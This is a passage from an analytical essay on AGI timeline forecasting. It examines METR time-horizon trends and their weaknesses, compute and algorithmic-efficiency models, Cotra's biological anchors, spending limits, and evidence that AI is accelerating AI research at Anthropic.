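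The index covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tests, but its unit is hard to interpret. If the record keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will reach 200 in the second half of 2028, and nobody knows what a model scoring 200 could do at work. Even today's scores are a poor guide to performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

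### Software tasks and clean scoring

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields METR has found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some kind of legal or managerial work is a hundred times shorter than in software but grows at the same rate, that work is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at 3.6 months per doubling and almost four at seven months. The date of strong AGI depends on these fields with shorter horizons, for which there is much less data.

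Automatic scoring creates a related problem, because a program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether the code is clear or fits the rest of the project. METR's *Notes* summarize a study in which software project maintainers said they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. However, they improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness may delay the projected dates without changing the trend. Even the messiest tasks in the set were tidier than most office work, so this result may not apply there.

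The November evaluation included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a doubling time for research judgment that could be extrapolated like the software trend.

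The most pointed criticism comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which extends METR's chart to recent models using their ECI scores, then compares the results with records of how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

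A 33-fold gap equals five doublings, which would delay the dates by about 18 months at the fast rate and three years at the slow one. The true gap may be smaller. Naam's comparison uses an estimate of METR's horizon rather than a direct measurement, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which would lower a model's success rate at every length. Still, METR's own results on messy tasks also suggest a gap, so forecasters should expect horizons in everyday work to be much shorter than 27 hours. The claimed slowdown in growth would matter more if it lasted, because it would undermine the trend itself, but four months is too short to establish that.

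### Too few long tasks

Until November, the results for the best models were based on very little data. METR's January test had 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original test had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could improve its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

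When data are this thin, small choices in the analysis visibly change the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

The new tasks directly address the shortage, so the latest result is harder to dismiss as the product of a saturated test. A 20% error also matters little for a forecast, since it amounts to about a third of a doubling, or five weeks at the fast rate. Gaming is harder to rule out. But if companies had merely trained for METR's test, their models should have improved little on other tests, and the ECI, which combines many benchmarks, has been rising too.

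### From half the time to dependable success

Work such as accounting requires a success rate well above 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a horizon of 27 hours at 50% would be roughly five hours at 80%. Because the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, requiring 80% success adds a fixed delay of about 8 months at the fast rate, or 16 at the slow one.

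The 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon if a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical and the logistic curve holds all the way up. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that is 8 minutes. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. The 99% horizon would then be 23 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

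A model with a 50% success rate can also be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that, among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users can learn which tasks a model handles well and give it those. When someone can recognize a correct answer, retrying also helps, but only on the tasks with mixed results.

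People fail at these tasks too. METR's professionals succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. Some of the failures probably happened because people gave up, and experts are far more reliable in a familiar job. Even so, the figure suggests that a 50% success rate is less of a failing on these tasks than it would be in accounting work.

### Whether the human times are fair

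METR's professionals came to each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would. In a small experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might therefore take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for someone doing familiar work. The shorter times are the relevant ones for a company deciding whether to replace an experienced employee, and using them makes the dates 8 to 15 months later at the fast rate.

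Other adjustments make models look better. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which ignores the time people spent on failures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Other plausible errors in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

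The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and this bias would grow as models moved on to longer tasks. Correcting it would make recent progress look faster. Apart from this uncertainty, the human times give much more reason to doubt the 27-hour figure than to doubt the rate of growth.

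### Does strong AGI need an infinite horizon?

Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. If a machine is at least as good as people at tasks of every length, its success rate may never fall below 50%. Some forecasters conclude that steady doubling of the time horizon can never reach AGI, since doubling a finite number always gives another finite number.

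That conclusion sets too high a standard for AI. People also fail more often as projects get longer, and nobody expects one engineer to complete half of all hundred-year projects. Strong AGI needs a horizon only long enough for the tasks that skilled people do. Nobody knows how long that is, and it differs between occupations. No horizon on software tasks, however long, would be enough to establish strong AGI, because a model that could write an operating system alone might still be unable to run a negotiation.

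### Could the trend be faster than exponential?

In a faster-than-exponential trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor, infinitely many doublings would take 3.6/0.1 = 36 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. It would reach a work year in about 17 months, rather than the 22 months it would take at a constant doubling time of 3.6 months.

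This is plausible because an agent may have to learn planning and error correction to go from one-hour to two-hour tasks, whereas someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year one. AI that speeds up AI research could also shorten the doubling time.

The data so far fit a switch to a faster exponential about as well as they fit continual acceleration. METR found that a plain exponential matched the horizons of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models such as o3, which could be a one-time improvement. METR's estimate of an 89-day doubling time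 for the period since 2024 is shorter than the 110 days it reported in November, but the two estimates used different tasks, so the doubling time hasn't clearly kept shrinking.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers recently increased their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from a low starting point, and they can't keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. The 3.6-month doubling time shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

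Measuring tasks in human time could account for part of any apparent acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems to work out how difficult METR's tasks are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress would therefore seem to speed up as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. But this can't explain the pace of 2025, when the leading horizon in METR's January data rose from one hour to more than five in nine months, well beyond that range.

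Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI capability has no true scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement. For example, over much the same period, the ECI has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year while time horizons have multiplied, so whether progress counts as "exponential" depends on the measure. A forecast should therefore name a threshold on a particular measure and explain what a model at that threshold could do.

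To show that horizons are growing faster than exponentially, METR would need to observe several successive doublings, each faster than the last, on a fixed set of tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Forecasters would also need to publish both curves in advance and see which one predicted the new results better. One new model's result isn't enough to distinguish the curves. In the example above, the accelerating trend reaches a work month less than a month before the steady one, while the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone covered more than three and a half doublings.

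## Model the growth of computing power and algorithms

The trend in time horizons will last only as long as its causes do. Forecasters can measure some of those causes directly: how much companies spend on computing, how many operations a dollar buys, and how much ability researchers get out of each operation. An input-based forecast works from these quantities to a date:

1. Estimate how much effective compute a developer would need to train strong AGI. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
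2. Project how fast the leading developers' effective compute will grow.
3. Find the year in which the supply meets the requirement.

### One year of growth

Effective compute is a product of three factors:

effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier that triples if a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the operations.

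Spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Moore's law, the long-run trend toward cheaper chips, amounts to a 32-fold improvement per decade in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), or about 1.4-fold a year. For algorithmic efficiency, Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold gain each year. A company whose spending grows like OpenAI's would therefore multiply its effective compute by

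3 × 1.4 × 6 ≈ 25

A 25-fold increase each year is 1.4 factors of ten. If strong AGI needed a million times the effective compute of today's best models, or six factors of ten, the company would have enough in 6/1.4 = 4.3 years, early in 2031.

As with time horizons, the growth rate matters most. A thousandfold error in the requirement moves this date by only about two years, but at fivefold growth the gap to the requirement would take 8.6 years to close. The calculation also assumes that a company's largest training run takes a constant share of its spending, which Anthropic's recent figures give reason to doubt.

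### The biological anchors model

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, a 2020 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation such AI would require, so Cotra based her guesses on biology.

| Anchor | Assumption about training |
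|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes as many operations as a human brain performs while growing up |
| Neural network (three versions) | The model is about as powerful as a brain and needs as much data as current methods would; each data point covers seconds, hours to weeks, or years of activity |
| Genome | The model has about as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes; each data point covers years |
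| Evolution | It takes as many operations as all animal brains have performed since nervous systems evolved |

If a brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. The evolution anchor is more than 10⁴⁰ operations. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that tiny worms called nematodes account for so much of that total that Cotra could ignore every other animal. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10²³ operations.

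Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. Combined with her growth projections, these weights gave a median in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 researchers could match its performance with 44 times fewer operations, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't test their methods on it directly. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox found in a 2025 review that algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year, while Cotra had expected it to grow by 30% a year. Effective compute as a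 whole had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected.

Suppose the distance from GPT-3 to AGI was twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold, so the date moves from about 2042 to 2032. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow.)

### What the anchors are worth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant, much as engineers couldn't build an airplane in 1900 but could by 1920. He is right that comparison with the brain is a poor guide to how much computation training needs. Evolution gave brains a head start that a new network lacks, while engineers can use methods that no brain uses, so the requirement could be higher or lower than any anchor. The lifetime anchor already looks too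 low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times that anchor, and they have not produced strong AGI.

The new method Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared, and larger training runs of the same general kind have kept producing better models. But he also argued that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first. His conclusion that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra expected now looks more accurate than her median forecast.

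The anchors differ by more than 15 orders of magnitude, which makes their average look arbitrary. Astral Codex Ten replies that the extremes roughly cancel out, so a forecaster who keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours to days gets almost the same date. This answers the complaint about worms, but it doesn't show that the middle anchor is right.

The blogger Nostalgebraist saw the model's weakness more clearly. He objected that the forecast looked elaborate but depended on one or two numbers, chiefly the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He also noted briefly that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, which is the part the forecast got wrong. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized her for using single values for quantities she should have treated as uncertain. As a result, the model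 gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

The main defense of the model is that better inputs can correct it. In 2023 Davidson published a version that included AI's contribution to research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Crox's growth rates, that version gives 2030. Sarma and colleagues find that compute-based models now generally center on the 2030s. Agreement with current opinion doesn't prove the corrected model right, since AGI has not arrived. Still, forecasters could trace Cotra's error to a particular number and replace it, which they couldn't do with a date chosen by intuition.

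### How fast do algorithms improve?

Ho and colleagues arrive at their sixfold estimate in four steps:

1. Take each model's capability score, *C*, calculated as for the Epoch Capabilities Index but on a smaller scale.
2. Find families of models that share the same training methods and data but differ in the number of training operations, *F*. Within a family, *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*. The slope *k* averages 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models.
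3. Hold *k* fixed and calculate *b* for the leading models. A higher *b* means that a model gets more ability from the same computation. It rose by 0.297 a year.
4. Convert that rise into saved computation: e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The slope is the least reliable part of the estimate because it comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold gain each year, while Llama 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues give an overall range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

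Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by an order of magnitude (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*), partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of methods and public data from each year (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) follows the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for all of training, including the later stages that most estimates miss.

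| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Fixed data and model size |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | Small training runs, 2019–2025 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | Old and new network designs, projected to large runs |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Leading models' benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | All training |
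| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 |

The second row converts six-year totals into a yearly rate. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models, so "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for much of what these studies measure. They caution that carefully selecting data may help small models more than large ones, and that better designs may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

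Some of the gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In Epoch AI's account of the results, the modern design needed about 6 times less computation in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The projected gain at 10²³ operations exceeds 20,000-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data explain most of it. The apparently steady stream of discoveries could therefore be a few old ideas that save more computation as training runs grow. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the projection spans five orders of magnitude and is weak evidence.

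The sixfold figure is a reasonable central estimate for leading models, but no forecast should depend on it being accurate to within a factor of two.

### Better models without larger training runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reports that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in ability (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Both findings bear directly on forecasts that count mainly hardware. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

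Other companies had probably passed 10²⁶ training operations by early 2026. A forecaster who ranked models by training operations alone would have expected Anthropic's to lag and missed most of the year's progress. Hardware-based forecasts that treat algorithms as a small correction, as Cotra's did, will tend to give dates that are too late.

Kaplan also writes that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. Studies of algorithmic progress rely on such estimates, so overestimating a new model's compute leads them to underestimate the quality of its algorithms. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a fourfold overestimate for the newest models lowers *b* by 0.168 × ln 4 = 0.23, which is equivalent to missing about nine months of progress.

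It would be a mistake to conclude that computing power no longer matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which

pace of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company that quadruples its research compute makes software progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45), even if its largest training run stays the same size. Algorithmic efficiency therefore depends partly on spending, and anything that stops spending from growing will eventually affect efficiency too.

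### What could limit growth

New computing capacity for AI is doubling every nine months worldwide, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. But fourfold growth in spending, combined with falling chip prices, increases computing power faster than the world's capacity is growing. Anthropic can keep up that pace only by taking a larger share of the world's chips each year, which can't go on indefinitely.

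Power and construction take longer to expand. Suppose a training run draws 100 megawatts and computation per run then grows fivefold a year, the recent rate for the largest runs. After four years, a run would use 625 times as much computation. Even if chips became four times as efficient, a run of the same length would need about 16 gigawatts, the output of about 16 large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread a run over several sites or more months, but this only postpones the problem. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of posts by Epoch AI, forecasts that no data center will have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that growth will return to its trend soon afterwards.

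If better data has driven most efficiency gains in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, those gains could also stall once developers have filtered the internet as well as they can. Patel and Han did not test whether text generated by models could sustain the gains, and they say they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

Money sets the firmest limit on the growth of computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Four more years of fourfold annual growth would bring this to $10 trillion, about a third of the current American economy. Revenue has kept up so far. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's grew even faster. Fortune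 has since reported that Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would still more than quadruple its revenue in a year. It also reported that OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in October and November.

Investors have become more doubtful. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the fall in technology shares to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, but companies have already bought or ordered much of the equipment they will use in 2027. If the fall lasts, it probably won't affect training until 2028 or later. Two months of falling prices don't justify a large change to a forecast.

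Companies might also slow down on purpose. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anyone forecasting from inputs has to state whether they assume such restraint.

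### Does the yearly chance of AGI fall after 2030?

Spending can't quadruple every year for much longer, so some forecasters argue that AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or become less likely in each year after that. Suppose, for example, that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, and that a forecaster thinks the effective compute it requires is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude. The chance of reaching AGI in a given period is then the share of that range that developers cross.

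| After 2030 | Growth per year | Chance in 2031 | Chance by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs grow as in 2020–2025 | 3.6 × 3 = 10.8-fold | 10% | About 100% |
| Spending is flat, algorithms keep their pace | 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold | 6% | 62% |
| Spending is flat, algorithms slow down | 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1-fold | 3% | 32% |

How much the yearly chance falls depends on how fast algorithms improve once spending stops growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect algorithmic progress to slow down. In their model, investment in computing also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale, time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Greenblatt's formula gives a more optimistic result, because it implies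 that a company can keep improving its algorithms at the same rate with a constant number of researchers and constant research compute.

The two models differ on whether ideas get harder to find. They may, because researchers can make some improvements only once, such as removing duplicated text from their training data or correcting the balance between model size and data. Anthropic's total spending on computing was growing fourfold a year while it made progress with modest training runs, so that progress does not clearly count against Whitfill and colleagues. Nobody has yet seen what happens to a leading developer's algorithms when its research compute stops growing.

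The 2030 boundary is also less fixed than the argument suggests. A prolonged loss of investor confidence could slow spending in 2028, while trillions of dollars in AI revenue could fund several more years of growth. AI systems that do much of the research might make up for a shortage of human researchers, though their experiments would also need computing power.

A slowdown in spending is likely enough to justify lowering the yearly chance of AGI after about 2030, perhaps by a third to two-thirds. This does not mean that AGI must arrive either by 2030 or not for generations. In the two slower cases in the table, AGI still has a 38% to 68% chance of arriving after 2040, so a forecaster who expects spending to level off should put more probability on the years after 2040 than a simple extrapolation of time horizons implies.

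## Model AI that speeds up AI research

A compute-based forecast needs a figure for how fast algorithms improve, and most past estimates come from a time when people did nearly all the research. AI now does a growing part of it, which creates a feedback loop:

1. A company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and analyze the results.
2. Its researchers find improvements sooner than they would have found them alone.
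3. The company uses those improvements to train a better model.
4. The better model takes over more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

When such a loop sustains itself, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, years of AI progress happen in a few months. All four steps of the loop already happen to some degree at the leading companies, so a forecaster mainly has to judge whether each round will take less time than the one before.

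### What makes the loop accelerate or fade

Research takes labor, from people or AI, and computing power to test ideas. Greenblatt's formula combines the two, but it leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency divides the pace of progress by 2^β if labor and compute stay the same. Then

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45 × efficiency^(−β)

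Suppose AI does all the research. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run about twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so labor doubles too. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(0.55 − β). Progress speeds up if β is below 0.55 and slows down if it is above.

| β | Change in pace after each doubling | Time for five doublings, if the first takes six months |
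|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% faster | 22 months |
| 0.55 | None | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 16% slower | 44 months |

If the company also doubled its experimental compute each time, the loop would accelerate in all three rows. Spending on chips can therefore sustain a loop that would otherwise fade. Nobody has a reliable value of β for research on leading AI models.

Tasks that AI can't do yet also limit the loop. If AI instantly finishes the tasks that used to fill 80% of a researcher's time, the researcher works five times as fast, and making AI even better at those tasks adds nothing. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Research could therefore stay at a modest speedup for some time and then accelerate sharply once AI can do the last few tasks.

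### The stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model follows this process through the milestones defined earlier:

- **Up to the Automated Coder**, AI speeds up programming while people direct the research.
- **From the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher**, code is cheap and progress depends on experimental compute and research taste. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, until people no longer add much.
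- **From the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI**, AI runs the research and becomes as good as top experts in every other field. The model treats this as more AI research.

The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a method they prefer, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

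months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1)/(current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. With these values, the formula gives 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, so the target would be reached in May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff surveys showed it rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but a METR experiment found an uplift of only between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With the other two values unchanged, a current uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029. If uplift keeps growing exponentially, even this large disagreement about its current value changes the date by less than two years.

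Lifland and colleagues also added to their model the time it takes to train a new system before a better algorithm can help with research. This delay lowers the chance of a very fast intelligence explosion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models.

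METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

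Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the wider comparison misleading. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right, so 1.4 is a serious alternative to the headline figure. "Twice as fast" also refers to points gained per year on an index, and doubling that rate need not double progress at real work.

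Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the usual rate of improvement before and after. Internal scores for unreleased models, which outsiders couldn't see, make that explanation less convincing.

METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny.

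Outsiders can't check the 80% guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would show whether the loop is likely to accelerate. METR took no payment for the work and chose to publish the conclusion, so the guess deserves some weight, but much less than a result that others could reproduce.

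METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting the threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

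### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published a forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They estimate that overall AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's central figures of 1.9 and 80% give about the same result: 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

The forecast draws on several methods:

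| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each index point adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
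| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and several depend on METR's interpretation of that data. Davidson's model also assumes that software alone can cause an intelligence explosion, which is part of what a forecaster needs to find out.

The February 2027 date deserves the most caution. The AI Futures Model is a simulation that its makers run many times with different assumptions. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Keeping only the runs that match METR's finding therefore leaves a small, unusual group in which automation has gone exceptionally fast. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, those are the wrong runs. Also requiring an acceleration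 of only 1.2 times in May made the forecasts later. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the same speedup twice. If AI has already made research faster, that speedup is part of why time horizons now double every 3.6 months. Someone who starts from that doubling time should add only the further acceleration they expect.

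These dates also assume no deliberate slowdown, which could prove wrong. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Amodei called in September for the industry to slow how quickly it improves its models. Forecasters using these dates have to account for a possible slowdown separately.

### Faster researchers or more experiments?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra explains why in three steps:

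1. Overall ability depends on software and training compute. If training compute keeps to its usual trend, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Research labor is only one input to software progress. If labor and experiments matter about equally, labor has to rise by roughly the square of the software speedup. For a range of 2 to 3, that gives 4 to 9.
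3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labor still, perhaps ten times as much as before.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, close to what Cotra's argument requires. But her calculation assumes that experimental compute stayed on trend, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks it almost certainly did not. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to give them more computing power, because otherwise they would have to wait to test their extra ideas.

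Greenblatt's formula shows how much this matters. Doubling experimental compute while labor stays the same gives

2^0.45 ≈ 1.37

so software progress becomes about 37% faster with no help from AI at all. If software supplies two-thirds of the growth in ability and larger training runs supply the rest, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1/3 + (2/3 × 1.37) = 1.24, the figure Tadepalli gives. The same calculation works for other combinations:

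| Labor uplift | Experimental compute, relative to trend | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.16 times | 1.10 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.37 times | 1.24 times |
| 3 | 1 | 1.83 times | 1.55 times |
| 5.3 | 1 | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 1 | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |

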